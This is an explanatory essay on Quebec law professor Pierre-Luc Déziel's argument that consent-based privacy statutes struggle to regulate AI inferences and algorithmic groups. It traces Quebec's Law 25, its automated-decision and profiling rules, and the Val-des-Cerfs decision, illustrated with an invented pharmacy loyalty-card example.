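# Pierre-Luc Déziel on whether privacy law can regulate artificial intelligence

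## Privacy law before the AI debate, and Déziel's way into it

Canadian privacy statutes regulate what organisations do with information about identifiable people. Legislators wrote the main ones between the early 1980s and 2000, with files, forms and databases in mind. Artificial intelligence systems now use the same kind of information for other purposes, such as picking out a face in a crowd or estimating the chance that an offender will reoffend. A legislature can govern these systems through privacy law, as one more use of personal information, and amend that law where it falls short. Or it can pass a separate AI law that imposes duties based on the system and its risks, whether or not the system handles personal information.

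Pierre-Luc Déziel, a professor of information technology law at Université Laval in Quebec City, published an article in 2018 on the limits of the right to privacy in the age of AI, and has worked on the legal protection of data ever since. Canada has still not chosen between the two courses. On 2 February 2026, the House of Commons privacy and ethics committee resumed a study of the challenges AI poses and how to regulate it (Chambre des communes, 2026).

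### How a privacy statute works

In *Contexte légal et éthique de la confidentialité et sécurité des données sensibles*, a set of slides for hospital researchers in Montreal, Déziel (2026) defines the right to privacy as the capacity to control how information about us circulates. He ties that capacity to autonomy and dignity, and lists the legal tools that put it into practice: consent, access to one's file, correction of errors, and de-indexing, a recent addition in Quebec that breaks the link between a person's name and a web page in search results.

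A data-protection statute turns this idea into a procedure that applies only to personal information. Under section 54 of Quebec's public-sector act, information is personal if it concerns a natural person and makes it possible to identify that person. Yesterday's rainfall is not personal information because it doesn't concern a person. A blood-pressure reading does, but if no one can trace it back to the patient, it falls outside the act, and the organisation that holds it has no obligations to the patient under the act.

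Courts have had to decide how likely identification must be for information to count as personal. In *Gordon v. Canada*, decided by the Federal Court in 2008, a journalist sought a government database of adverse drug reactions, including the province each report came from. Health Canada withheld the province because it might help someone identify a patient, and the court agreed. Under the court's test, which applies to the federal statute covering government departments, information is personal if there is a serious possibility that someone could use it to identify the individual, alone or together with information from other sources. A birth date and a postal code may therefore be personal information together even where neither would be alone. Déziel (2019), in *Les modèles du contrôle et des biens communs*, quotes this test and describes the reading of Quebec's own definition as broad,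 asking in brackets whether it is too broad.

Once the statute applies, the organisation needs a purpose. Article 37 of the Civil Code of Québec, the province's general code of private law, sets out the model. Anyone who opens a file on another person must have a serious and legitimate reason, and may gather only information relevant to the file's stated purpose. They need the person's consent or legal authorisation to pass the information to third parties or use it for purposes incompatible with the stated one.

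Consent therefore depends on purpose, because people consent to their information being used for something. This is simple when a clinic wants a telephone number to confirm an appointment. It was much harder for PULSAR, a health-data project at Laval that planned to pool existing research databases with readings from mobile apps and wearable sensors. Déziel (2018), in *Les enjeux éthiques relatifs à la gestion des renseignements personnels de santé*, asked how such a project could obtain consent for purposes not yet decided. One option was an open consent, given once and in general terms. Another was a "dynamic" consent, which would let people trace what happened to their information and decide on new uses as they came up. Dynamic consent gives people more control, but Déziel noted that the interfaces would be difficult to run and that participants might tire of the alerts. He saw no easy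 solution for older data either, because researchers who wanted to reuse data from one study in another would have to go back to the participants or remove whatever identified them.

Privacy statutes start from control by the individual, but they have always let some uses go ahead without consent. As Quebec's public-sector act stood in 2019, section 59 barred a public body from releasing personal information unless the person agreed, with exceptions that included research. Under section 125, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), which enforces Quebec's privacy statutes, could authorise a researcher to receive identifiable records without asking the people in them. The CAI had to be satisfied that the project was not frivolous, that the research could not succeed without identifiable records, and that the researcher would keep them confidential. Déziel concluded in his 2019 slides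 that consent is not the only legal basis for sharing data and that scientific research is a valid ground for bypassing it.

After collection, the person may ask to see the file and demand that any mistake in it be corrected. A regulator supervises the whole arrangement and hears complaints. In Quebec this is the CAI, and under the federal statutes it is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

An ordinary purchase shows how the steps fit together. Oulaï, Kablan and Mignault (2023), in *L'exigence du consentement en matière de protection des données personnelles du consommateur*, observe that merchants can also use their dealings with consumers to gather valuable information about them. Suppose that Marie takes out a loyalty card at a pharmacy chain in Quebec City. The chain records her name, telephone number and purchases, and states on the form that the purpose is to award points. Her name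 makes the list of purchases personal information, so the private-sector act applies. If the chain later wants to sell the list to an insurer, it must ask her again, because the sale has nothing to do with points. She can ask to see the list, and if it includes another customer's prescriptions, she can insist that the chain remove them. If the chain refuses, she can go to the CAI.

At nearly every stage, Marie makes the decision or at least takes the first step. Lawyers call this individual control. It works well as long as she knows the file exists and can tell roughly what will happen if she says yes.

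### The law in force in 2018

Privacy statutes differ from the constitutional right to privacy, although the two share a vocabulary. The constitutional right limits what the state may do to a person. Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, for instance, protects people against unreasonable search and seizure. Privacy statutes set everyday duties for organisations that hold personal information, whether or not there has been a search or seizure.

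Déziel gave an example of a constitutional problem around the start of 2023, in an interview with ULaval nouvelles, the university's news service. Police who want to search a home or tap a telephone must get a specific warrant. He said no specific warrant existed for facial recognition in a public place, even though the practice is intrusive. A rule about consent to data collection would help little there, since police do not ask people in a crowd for permission.

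Quebec has another layer of privacy law between the constitution and the statutes. Section 5 of its Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms gives every person a right to respect for private life, which applies against employers, newspapers and neighbours as well as the state. Trudel, in *Le droit à la vie privée en droit civil québécois*, treats privacy as both a fundamental right and a matter of civil fault, so a person who invades someone's privacy may have to pay damages. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and someone has to bring it. The data-protection statutes apply from the moment data is collected, which is one reason the debate over AI has focused on them.

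Déziel counts more than 25 such statutes in Canada today, spread over the public sector, the private sector and health. Three of them matter most for what follows:

- Quebec's public-sector act, of 1982, covers ministries, municipalities, schools and other public bodies. It also gives the public access to government documents, hence its long official name, the Act respecting access to documents held by public bodies and the protection of personal information.
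- Quebec's private-sector act, in force since 1994, covers businesses in the province, from Marie's pharmacy to a landlord who checks a tenant's credit.
- The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, or PIPEDA, is the federal statute for the private sector. Parliament passed it in 2000. It gives way to provincial law where a province has a similar statute of its own, as Quebec does, but even in Quebec it governs banks, airlines, telephone companies and other businesses under federal jurisdiction.

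All three were still in force in 2018 and rest on the procedure described above. Because of their age, they leave out some later developments. When Quebec amended its two acts in 2021, in the reform now known as Law 25, Déziel singled out profiling and biometric data as new realities that the amended law took into account.

### Inferences, profiles and groups

So far, Marie's file contains only information she provided and records of what she did at the till. The AI debate is largely about what a system can add to such a file, and a few terms recur in that debate.

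An inference is a new statement about a person, true or false, that a system derives from other data. The chain's software might calculate from Marie's shopping hours that she probably works nights. She never told the chain this, and it may be wrong, since she may have a newborn at home and no job.

Profiling means using personal information to assess or predict a person's characteristics, such as their health, interests, behaviour or performance at work. The chain profiles Marie if it uses her purchases to estimate how likely she is to switch to a competitor, or whether she is developing a chronic illness. An inference is a single statement about someone, and profiling is the activity of producing and relying on such statements.

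To profile Marie, the software compares her with other customers and may place her in an algorithmic group, a set of people whom a system treats alike because their data share a pattern. The group might be everyone who shops after midnight and pays in cash. Unlike members of a trade union or a congregation, these shoppers most likely don't know that their group exists. A paper from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy points out that this kind of software may be able to identify groups without even the analysts who run it being aware of it.

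Group harm, finally, is harm that people suffer as members of a group, and it may not involve a breach of any one member's privacy. Suppose the chain stops offering discounts to the midnight shoppers because its software predicts that they will buy anyway, so each of them pays a little more. Nobody has leaked Marie's file or read it out of curiosity, and its entries may all be correct. Anti-discrimination law offers no obvious remedy, because it works from a list of protected characteristics, such as race, gender and disability, that does not include shopping at midnight. The same paper makes this point about computer-generated groups in general, and adds that it becomes hard to establish whether a given person has been profiled or discriminated against at all.

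### Déziel's route to the subject

Déziel came to these questions by studying disease surveillance. He studied political science at McGill University and political theory at Sciences Po in Paris, then wrote a doctoral thesis in law at the Université de Montréal on protecting privacy in the age of biosecurity, roughly the effort to guard populations against epidemics and other biological threats. The Canada Research Chair in Collaborative Culture in Health Law and Policy, with which he was associated, reports that he defended the thesis in 2014 under the law professor Karim Benyekhlef, though *Pierre-Luc Déziel*, a profile from the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, gives 2015. The Chair describes his main interest at the time as the effect of infectious-disease monitoring on the right to privacy. Individuals have limited control over their information in that field,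 since a doctor who diagnoses certain infections must report them whether or not the patient agrees. Lacroix, Deschênes and colleagues (2004) had already analysed the Canadian rules on such reporting for the federal health department in *The Reporting and Management of Personal Information and Personal Health Information*. Covid-19 made the subject topical again. LexisNexis Canada's (2020) legal guide to the coronavirus included a chapter on national security and individual freedoms in an emergency, taken from a book on health information in the age of biosecurity that ScholarLink's *Dr. Pierre Luc Déziel* lists among his works.

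He has taught at Laval since 2016. According to CIFAR's *Pierre-Luc Déziel*, a profile from a Canadian research organisation, his main aim is to find out what people expect when others use their personal information, and so work out how Canada should define privacy rights. He does this in the PULSAR slides, where he interprets a 2017 survey of Canadians commissioned by the health-technology agency Canada Health Infoway. He concluded that people valued medical research and were willing to share their records for it, but cared about consent and clearly wanted to know who had opened their files. They were less enthusiastic about linking databases. At Laval's Institute Intelligence and Data he leads the work on ethics, confidentiality and social acceptability, and at OBVIA, a Quebec-based observatory on the effects of AI and digital technology on society, he has co-led the work on law, cyberjustice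 and cybersecurity. In 2018, the year of his article on algorithmic groups and the limits of individual control, he and Benyekhlef also published an 868-page textbook on privacy law in Quebec and Canada, which a Université d'Ottawa (2022) course outline recommends for further reading.

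## 2018 to 2019: why individual control misses inferences and groups

Déziel's article *Les limites du droit à la vie privée à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle* appeared in *Les Cahiers de propriété intellectuelle*, a Quebec law journal. Its subtitle, as given by CIFAR, names algorithmic groups, individual control and the information-processing cycle. The cycle runs from collection through use (including analysis), disclosure and retention to destruction. Maclure and Saint-Pierre's *Le nouvel âge de l'intelligence artificielle*, a wider survey of AI ethics in the same issue, covers privacy, the transparency of algorithms and the effects of automation on work.

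*Protection de la vie privée dans le contexte des plateformes en ligne* (Albert-Rochette, Lavis and Meunier, 2023) cites Déziel's article for the claims that seemingly harmless data about a person's online activity can reveal precise facts about that person, and that platforms can use such analysis to sort people into algorithmic groups and choose their advertising accordingly. Both claims are a problem for a law that relies on consent, and other writers have worked out much of the reasoning. According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Pourquoi et comment protéger les données personnelles émergentes* (2019), Déziel assigned three of these writers for a class on "emerging" personal data that he taught on 7 June 2019, and listed his own article as optional reading.

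### Consent comes before the inference

Marie consented at the collection stage, when she signed up for her loyalty card. The form could not have included the prediction that she works nights, because that inference arose later, at the stage of use, when the chain's software compared her purchases with other records.

In principle, the law requires the chain to ask Marie again before it starts predicting her health, just as it would before selling her purchases to an insurer. But the chain first has to recognise the prediction as a new purpose and tell her about it. If it does neither, she is unlikely to notice the prediction.

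One of the set readings, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, shows how accurate such predictions already were in 2013. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel studied the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers who had supplied demographic details and taken personality tests. They reduced the Likes to 100 underlying patterns and used regression, a standard statistical technique, to predict personal traits from those patterns. Given one gay man and one straight man picked at random, the model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time. The figure was 95% for African American and white users, and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay groups, so the model must have drawn mostly on less obvious Likes.

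Those percentages describe pairs of people, one from each category. They do not mean the model would label 88% of all men correctly, and when a trait is rare, a model that ranks people well can still produce many false positives. The method is also simple by present standards and used only one kind of record, while a retailer or platform now has many more kinds.

Auclair and Maclure (2021) wrote in *The right to privacy* that organisations can infer sensitive attributes from information that is usually harmless on its own, often without the person's knowledge, and then use the inferences to manipulate, profile or discriminate. They concluded that Canadian legislation did not adequately protect people from this, and that Bill C-11, a federal privacy reform then before Parliament, would not either.

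Few people read privacy policies, and Albert-Rochette and colleagues cite an estimate that reading them all would take about 25 days a year. They also point to *Douez v. Facebook*, a 2017 case in which the Supreme Court of Canada observed that staying offline is not a real choice in the age of the internet. But even a customer who had plenty of alternatives and read every word of the form could not learn from it about a correlation that the chain's analysts won't find until next year.

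Another set reading, Birnhack's *A Process-based Approach to Informational Privacy and the Case of Big Medical Data* (2019), connects this to the processing cycle. Birnhack describes data-protection law as linear. It regulates each step from the creation of a piece of personal data to its deletion, so that the person it concerns keeps some control throughout. Big-data analysis takes data out of its original setting, mixes it with other data and searches the mixture for patterns, in no fixed order. Birnhack found that medical researchers often ignored data-protection law or assumed that it no longer concerned them, because someone else had collected the records and they worked with de-identified copies. Birnhack argued, on grounds of human dignity, that the person should have some control in every phase. So even the readings Déziel chose included a case for extending individual control rather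 than giving up on it.

### Predictions from other people's data

Even if Marie controlled her own data in every phase, a prediction about her could still depend heavily on what other people have disclosed. An invented example with round numbers illustrates this.

Suppose the chain has 1,000 cardholders in one town. In a survey, 200 of them disclose that they have diabetes and agree that the chain may use their answers to build a predictive model. The other 800, including Marie, tell the chain nothing about their health. The chain's analysts look for purchases that are more common among the 200, then score the 800 by how closely their purchases match this pattern. Say 80 of the 800 have diabetes, and the model correctly flags three-quarters of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 720.

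| Customers who disclosed nothing | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have diabetes | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Do not have diabetes | 72 | 648 | 720 |
| Total | 132 | 668 | 800 |

The chain now holds a health prediction about 132 people, including Marie, even though none of them mentioned their health to it. The prediction is right for 60 of them and wrong for 72.

The 200 can't do much for her either. If one of them withdraws consent, the analysts still have 199 examples and the model hardly changes. Most of the 200 would have to refuse together to stop the predictions, and they have little reason to, since the predictions are about other people. The chain obtained valid consent from everyone who answered the survey when it collected their data. Any harm arises later, at the stage of use, and affects the 132.

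The law still covers part of Marie's case. The model also needed her purchases, which are personal information. A score filed under her name very probably is too, though the legal status of inferences was unsettled enough to come up in the Val-des-Cerfs decision of 2022. But she has no say over the survey answers that gave her purchases their new meaning.

Social networks have the same problem on a much larger scale. Albert-Rochette and colleagues argue that a person who lets a platform analyse their activity also exposes their contacts and people who resemble them, including some who never opened an account. They conclude that joining a platform is a collective choice, although the law treats it as a private one.

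### Groups whose members do not know each other

Now suppose the chain stops offering the 132 a discount worth $5 a month. Each of them loses $60 a year, and together they lose $7,920. Probably no one would complain, because no one would hire a lawyer over $60 and none of the 132 knows the others exist.

The chain could also do this without keeping names. It could delete the scores and program its tills to withhold the coupon from any basket that matches the pattern. Privacy law applies at each stage of the cycle only if there is an identifiable person, and at the till there may not be one. The harm arises at the end of the use stage, when the chain applies the pattern, and affects anyone whose basket matches it.

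In his interview with ULaval nouvelles, Déziel distinguished facial recognition, which identifies a person, from software that reads facial features anonymously, and said the anonymous kind also raised concerns. The article recalls the controversy over a pilot project that used video to analyse how customers behaved at Place Ste-Foy, a Quebec City shopping centre.

The remaining set reading was the introduction to *Group Privacy* (2016), a collection edited by Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot. The editors start by observing that much data analysis targets types of people, and that whoever runs it may have no interest in any particular individual. If so, rules that protect individuals from identification may leave the type exposed. Philosophers dispute who would hold a right to group privacy. The term could be shorthand for each member's own right to privacy, or the group itself could hold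 the right.

Floridi defends the stronger view in a chapter of the same book. The usual objection is that algorithmic groups exist only because an analyst chose certain variables. Floridi agrees that analysts design groups, but argues that we can then ask whether their purpose was justified. He also argues that if the law can treat a group as a single unit for other rights, it can do so for privacy. On this view, sometimes only the group has a privacy claim.

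That may settle whether a group can have a right, but the group still needs someone to exercise it. Unlike a trade union, the 132 customers have no officers who can go to court for them. The only membership list is the chain's own, and it will change the next time the analysts update the model. *Privacidad de grupo* (Castillo Parrilla, 2023) treats group privacy as a challenge for data-protection law in Europe too, so the difficulty does not come only from how Canadian statutes are drafted. It also arises outside privacy statutes. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a 2022 federal bill that never passed, also defined harm as harm to an individual.

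Class actions are a partial exception. In 2022 the Quebec Superior Court authorised one against Google over its alleged collection of data from internet users without notice or consent. Albert-Rochette and colleagues note that it covers people with and without Google accounts. A class action combines losses too small for anyone to sue over alone, but someone must first discover the practice, and the claim must rest on a breach of the members' own rights. A class action would therefore fit the Google case better than the anonymous rule at the till.

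### Judged by the record of similar people

Déziel published a second article in 2018, in *Archives de philosophie du droit*, on the use of personal information in predictive justice. Its case study was the actuarial tools that courts and prisons use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. The results can affect a prisoner's security level or chance of parole.

Such a tool works like an insurance table. An assessor gives the offender points for items such as age and number of past convictions, adds them up, and looks at what happened to earlier offenders with the same total. If 40 of 100 earlier offenders reoffended within five years, the tool assigns the new person a 40% risk. That number is the earlier group's reoffending rate. The new person will either reoffend or not, and may differ from the group in ways the tool does not measure.

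Consent has almost no role here, because a prisoner cannot refuse to have a file. Correction helps a little. If the file lists five convictions and there were only three, the prisoner can have the entry changed and the score will drop. But correction can't fix a poorly matched comparison group, because the mismatch doesn't make any entry in the file wrong.

A Canadian case from the same year suggests that existing law can offer some protection. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged several psychological and actuarial tools, arguing that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous offenders. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the federal prison service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about offenders was accurate. The service had known of the concern for years and had not looked into it. An old rule about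 accurate files thus applied to the tools themselves, and the Court's declaration mattered for other Indigenous prisoners as well as for Ewert. But the case took years of litigation and depended on Ewert knowing which tools the service had used on him, while Marie has never heard of the model that scored her.

### Attempts to repair control

The most direct fix would be to give people rights over inferences like those they already have over the facts in their files. The Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie (2020), a Quebec government advisory body, proposed a right to modify an inference, opinion or judgment that an automated system produced. In the pharmacy example, this could help the 72 customers whom the model flagged by mistake, if they found out. Even then, Marie might have to show the chain medical evidence that she does not have diabetes, and so disclose information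 she had kept to herself. The right would do little for the 60 customers whom the model flagged correctly, because they have no error to fix. They would want the chain to delete the score or stop using it.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy reports that researchers and policy advisers have called for group-based privacy rights and a separate legal category for inferred data. The category would at least remove doubt about whether a score counts as personal information, but group rights would again raise the question of who can exercise them.

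Data trusts are an attempt to answer that question. In a trust, one person hands over property to a trustee, who must manage it for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. In a data trust, many people entrust their personal data, or their rights over it, to a trustee who deals with companies on their behalf. Albert-Rochette and colleagues think Quebec law is rather well suited to this. Under the Civil Code, property in trust belongs to none of the parties, which avoids some of the difficulty of deciding who owns data, and the Code already provides for trusts that serve the general interest. A trustee could read the policies that members never read, enforce rights they rarely use, and negotiate with the combined bargaining power of all the members. Unlike a platform, which has shareholders to satisfy, the trustee could not put other interests first.

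They nevertheless reject data trusts as a realistic solution, mainly because trusts still depend on individual choice. People have to decide whether to join a trust and which one, so those who could not understand a privacy policy would now have to understand a trust deed. Data about one member also concerns other people who have not agreed to entrust it, and it may be impossible to withdraw one member's data without affecting someone else's. The practical objections are nearly as serious. Trustees would take on liability without being able to profit from the data, so members would probably have to pay, and wealthier people could buy stronger protection. The largest trusts might also displace the others and become powerful intermediaries themselves.

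The pharmacy example shows this. If 150 of the 200 customers with diabetes put their survey answers in a trust and the trustee refuses the chain access, the analysts still have 50 examples. The model may get worse, but it could then flag more people by mistake. A trust would protect the 132 only if it controlled nearly all the relevant data, and membership would then hardly be an individual choice.

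Albert-Rochette and colleagues prefer a duty of loyalty, under which a platform would have to act in its users' best interests whether or not anyone had set up a trust. They argue that Canadian courts could already derive this duty from the common law of fiduciary relationships, the rules that bind people who hold power over others' interests. A court would consider the users' vulnerability, the platform's discretion, the interest at stake, and whether the platform had undertaken to act for its users. That undertaking seems the hardest to establish for a company that earns its money from advertising. The duty has a clear advantage over consent, since Marie would not have to foresee anything or even know about the model. But platforms would have to change their business practices profoundly, and the three authors expect them to resist.

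A legislature could also regulate inferences directly by limiting their production or their use. When the CAI held a consultation on AI and personal information in early 2020, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) objected to limits on production. It argued that they would rule out most complex AI systems, including very effective ones, and that programmers might find them hard to build in. It suggested combining privacy-conscious design, informed consent, technical and organisational checks, and a right for individuals to negotiate the result a system proposes. According to IID's *A White Paper on the Challenges of Privacy*, Déziel took part in a separate response to the consultation, a white paper from OBVIA. *Rethinking the protection of personal information* (2020) says that the white paper brought together researchers in law, computer engineering and health, and aimed to propose a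 joint approach across their disciplines.

Auclair (2023) argues in *Penser la protection de la vie privée au-delà du paradigme du contrôle* that individual control cannot adequately protect people from predictive analysis, so the law should regulate how inferences are used, based on whether each use is legitimate. To judge legitimacy, Auclair draws on an approach that weighs risks beyond those privacy law has traditionally covered, and on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under that theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it respects the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to an employer.

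This puts the legal check at the stage where the harm arises. A rule against setting prices by predicted illness would protect all 132 customers, whether or not the model was right about them, and none of them would have to consent, complain or know that the others exist. It would also let the chain use the same score for other purposes, such as sending a leaflet about free diabetes screening, if the regulator thought them legitimate. People will disagree about what is legitimate, though. The 72 healthy customers might find the leaflet alarming, and some of the other 60 might find it intrusive.

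Rules on use also make it less clear why the issue belongs in a privacy statute. The 132 lose $60 each whether the chain records a score under their names or applies the anonymous rule at the till, but only the named score clearly involves personal information. To cover both, a legislature would have to make the duty depend on the harmful use, or leave the anonymous version to consumer or anti-discrimination law. Albert-Rochette and colleagues similarly conclude that the right to privacy, even in a collective form, does not protect people adequately on online platforms, and that other areas of regulation are needed.

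## 2020 to 2024: how far Quebec's new privacy law reaches AI

When the Quebec government introduced Bill 64 on 12 June 2020, it promised to give citizens back full control of their personal information (Cabinet de la ministre de la Justice, *Projet de loi 64*, 2020). Déziel had written about the limits of control as an idea two years earlier. But the bill also contained rules on profiling and automated decisions that Quebec's older statutes lacked, and some of these rules do not depend on consent.

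### The hearings of September 2020

Déziel spoke to the National Assembly's Committee on Institutions for 45 minutes on 24 September 2020, according to IID's *Our researcher Pierre-Luc Déziel in a parliamentary committee*. Most of what he said was about researchers, judging by the law firm BLG's *Summary of Special Consultations and Public Hearings on Québec's Bill 64* (2020). The summary includes nothing from him on profiling, automated decisions or consent.

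Déziel first addressed the limits of the statute's scope. The bill distinguished de-identified information, which no longer identifies anyone directly, from anonymised information, which no longer allows identification at all. He thought both definitions were too vague. He said researchers can often make the risk of identification very low but can hardly ever eliminate it. He suggested a threshold based on the probability that someone could identify a person, as in Ontario's health legislation, so that data with a small remaining risk could count as anonymised.

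He also criticised the bill's plan to reduce the CAI's part in approving researchers' access to personal information. The change was meant to save time, but he expected it to cause new delays because researchers would have to interpret the law themselves and would interpret it differently. He preferred to train researchers, authorise them for a whole research programme instead of one project at a time, and audit them regularly. He thought the usual test of whether the information is necessary suited research badly, since researchers are looking for something unknown and can't say exactly how they will use the data, so he proposed asking whether it is relevant instead. AI developers have a similar difficulty with purposes they cannot foresee, as the CAI had noted earlier that year.

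Déziel supported the CAI's new powers, including penalties that vary with the size of the organisation and the gravity of the offence, but said the CAI would need more money and staff. The CAI told the committee that it had 67 employees.

Daniel Therrien, then the federal Privacy Commissioner, testified the same day. Therrien (2020), in *Appearance before the Committee on Institutions of the National Assembly of Quebec*, supported the bill's stricter consent rules but called it "neither realistic nor reasonable" to ask people to agree to every possible use of their data. He warned that organisations could use consent to justify objectively unreasonable practices, and that a refusal could sometimes harm the public interest. He pointed to European law, which also permits uses that serve a public task or an organisation's legitimate interests, as long as they respect basic rights. He was wary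 of an exception in the bill that let organisations reuse information without consent for a purpose consistent with the original one, because they might read it to allow almost anything.

Other witnesses raised concerns closer to the pharmacy example. Option consommateurs, a consumer group, worried that large online companies would raise prices based on behavioural analysis, and asked for a ban on processing that exploits consumers economically. The provincial ethics commission said that inferred data escapes consent requirements and that the law could forbid organisations from creating some kinds of it. The CAI wanted to outlaw certain profiling, such as using facial features to determine sexual orientation. The insurers, by contrast, said most of their decisions were already automated and asked for more flexible rules. They also wanted to be free to use de-identified or anonymised data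 to build new predictive models.

### What Law 25 requires

The Assembly adopted the bill on 21 September 2021 by 116 votes to none, according to the National Assembly of Quebec's *Projet de loi n° 64* (2020). The bill became Law 25, which amended the public-sector and private-sector acts but kept their basic procedure.

The law's most direct rule on AI covers decisions based exclusively on automated processing of personal information. Under section 12.1 of the private-sector act, a business must tell the person that it made the decision this way, no later than when it tells them the outcome. It must also let them put their case to an employee who is in a position to review the decision. If the person asks, the business must tell them which personal information it used, the main reasons and factors behind the decision, and that they may have the information corrected. Public bodies have a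 matching duty.

Suppose Marie applies for the pharmacy chain's credit card and software rejects her within seconds. She now has a right to learn that no human made the decision, and if the software counted a debt she has already paid, she can say so to someone who can change the result. In *La protection des renseignements personnels n'est pas qu'une affaire de vie privée*, the Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse had asked for more, including rights to contest an automated decision and to demand human intervention. The rule as adopted doesn't let Marie refuse automated treatment in the first place.

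The word "exclusively" also makes the section easier to avoid. If a clerk looks at the software's recommendation before approving it, the business can argue that the section doesn't apply, even if the clerk almost never disagrees. The timing of the notice also depends on the business announcing its decision, and the chain announces nothing when it withholds a coupon from Marie.

The profiling rule applies earlier, when an organisation collects information using technology that can identify, locate or profile the person. The organisation must say that it uses such technology and explain how to activate those functions. The word "activate" is important because the first version of the bill would have left the functions on until the person objected. The adopted text reversed this, as Mondaq's *The beginning of a new era for the private sector* explains. Deeth Williams Wall (2021) therefore advised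 organisations to make sure profiling was off by default.

This is an improvement for people who never open the settings menu. A loyalty-card app that tracks customers around the shop must start with tracking switched off. The rule's reach is less clear when the till only records sales and analysts at head office use the records for profiling months later, because the chain could argue that the till has no profiling function. Even where the rule applies, each person decides only about their own data, so a company can still learn about diabetes from the 200 customers who said yes and apply the pattern elsewhere.

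An organisation must also carry out a privacy impact assessment before it acquires, develops or overhauls an information system that handles personal information. The assessment covers the whole project and takes place before any customer has a reason to complain. At the hearings, Éloïse Gratton, a privacy lawyer at BLG, objected that there was no minimum threshold, so businesses would have to assess even trivial changes. Under Law 25, the depth of the assessment depends on factors such as the sensitivity and quantity of the information. The CAI wanted to add an algorithmic impact analysis that would consider every fundamental right, but the legislature did not require one.

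Quebec already had rules on biometrics, such as fingerprints or facial measurements, in a separate statute on information technology, but according to the CAI, many organisations didn't know about them. Those rules require organisations to get express consent before using biometrics to verify someone's identity. Law 25 tightened the duty to notify the CAI, and organisations must now report a biometric database at least 60 days before it goes into service.

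An organisation that no longer needs personal information for its original purpose must destroy it, or anonymise it and keep it for a serious and legitimate purpose. The CAI had wanted to remove the anonymisation option because, it argued, AI makes it uncertain whether anyone can anonymise data permanently. The final definition is closer to the approach Déziel had recommended. Information counts as anonymised if it is, at all times, reasonably foreseeable in the circumstances that it irreversibly no longer allows anyone to identify the person. "Reasonably foreseeable" allows for a small risk, though "irreversibly" makes the standard strict.

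According to Mondaq's *Proposed amendments to Québec privacy law*, businesses that break these rules, including the automated-decision rule, face administrative penalties of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. In penal proceedings before a court, the maximum is $25 million or 4%. For a chain with a turnover of $2 billion, the 2% comes to $40 million, while the missing discounts in the pharmacy example were worth $7,920 a year. Detection is a bigger weakness than the size of the penalties, because the CAI is a small regulator with many organisations to watch. It also cannot impose administrative penalties on public bodies, according to BLG's *Réforme des lois québécoises en matière de protection des renseignements personnels*, so a school or a hospital risks less than a shop does.

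The law came into force in stages. The biometric rules applied from 22 September 2022. The new penalties and the provisions on automated decisions, impact assessments and anonymisation followed a year later, according to Torys' *Bill 64's adoption confirms overhaul of Quebec private sector privacy law* (2021). The last stage, in September 2024, gave people the right to a copy of their data in a format that another organisation's software can read (data portability).

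### The Val-des-Cerfs decision

None of these provisions settles whether a prediction is subject to the same rules as the facts it is based on. The CAI addressed that question in a November 2022 decision about the Val-des-Cerfs school service centre, which runs public schools around Granby, east of Montreal. The centre had developed a tool that analysed pupils' data to predict which sixth-graders were at risk of dropping out later.

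The CAI held that these inferences were personal information because they concerned identifiable pupils. It also held that the centre collected personal information when it generated them.

The second holding has greater consequences because Quebec's acts allow an organisation to collect only the information it needs, even if the person consents to more. If creating a prediction counts as collecting it, the organisation must be able to explain why it needs the prediction, even if it collected the underlying facts lawfully.

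Under this test, the chain would need a serious and legitimate purpose for the diabetes score other than awarding loyalty points, which doesn't require knowing who has diabetes. The test applies whether or not the score is accurate, so it protects the 60 customers with diabetes as well as the 72 whom the model flagged by mistake. The duty falls on the chain, so none of the 132 would have to read a form or withdraw consent.

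So Val-des-Cerfs closes much of the gap between consent and inference, at least for predictions attached to a name, by shifting the question from what the person agreed to towards what the organisation needs. What counts as a need is still somewhat uncertain. A school that wants to help struggling pupils has a strong case and a retailer that wants to save money on coupons has a poor one, but an insurer that wants to set premiums more exactly falls somewhere in between.

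### Harm without an identifiable person

The decision doesn't help against the anonymous rule at the pharmacy till, because that rule involves no prediction about an identifiable person. Law 25 gives the chain a lawful way to create such a rule, since it may anonymise its old records and keep using them for a serious and legitimate purpose. Saving on coupons may or may not count as such a purpose, but the customer has no file to inspect and may have no decision about them to challenge.

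When the CAI consulted on AI in 2020, several respondents said that a system may use personal information only during training and still put individuals or the community at risk afterwards. The CAI agreed, so it wanted the wider algorithmic analysis. A privacy assessment would require the chain to study how it protects its customers' data, but would not clearly require it to check whether people with diabetes end up paying more.

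Déziel raised the same kind of concern about anonymous facial analysis in a January 2023 interview with Université Laval's news service, and the Place Ste-Foy controversy is another example. A rule that depends on identification works poorly in such cases.

On the whole, though, he welcomed the reform. He said it revived Quebec's privacy legislation and put the province in a fairly good position compared with other jurisdictions. He considered the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 the international model, a strong law that had inspired Quebec's. He also expected a separate law on health information to follow soon.

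His main example of what the law still lacked was a specific warrant for police facial recognition, which Law 25's biometric rules do not provide. Déziel had written about the same area of law in 2022, in a chapter on the idea of control in the law of searches under the Canadian Charter.

In the interview, Déziel also gave a reason for protecting privacy that doesn't rest on individual choice. He argued that the more transparent people become to organisations, the more power those organisations gain over them. A company that knows what people eat, read and listen to can more easily influence or even manipulate them, and democracy depends on a fair division of power. In his view, the worst outcome would be for citizens to lose interest in privacy because they had decided it was too late or too difficult to protect.

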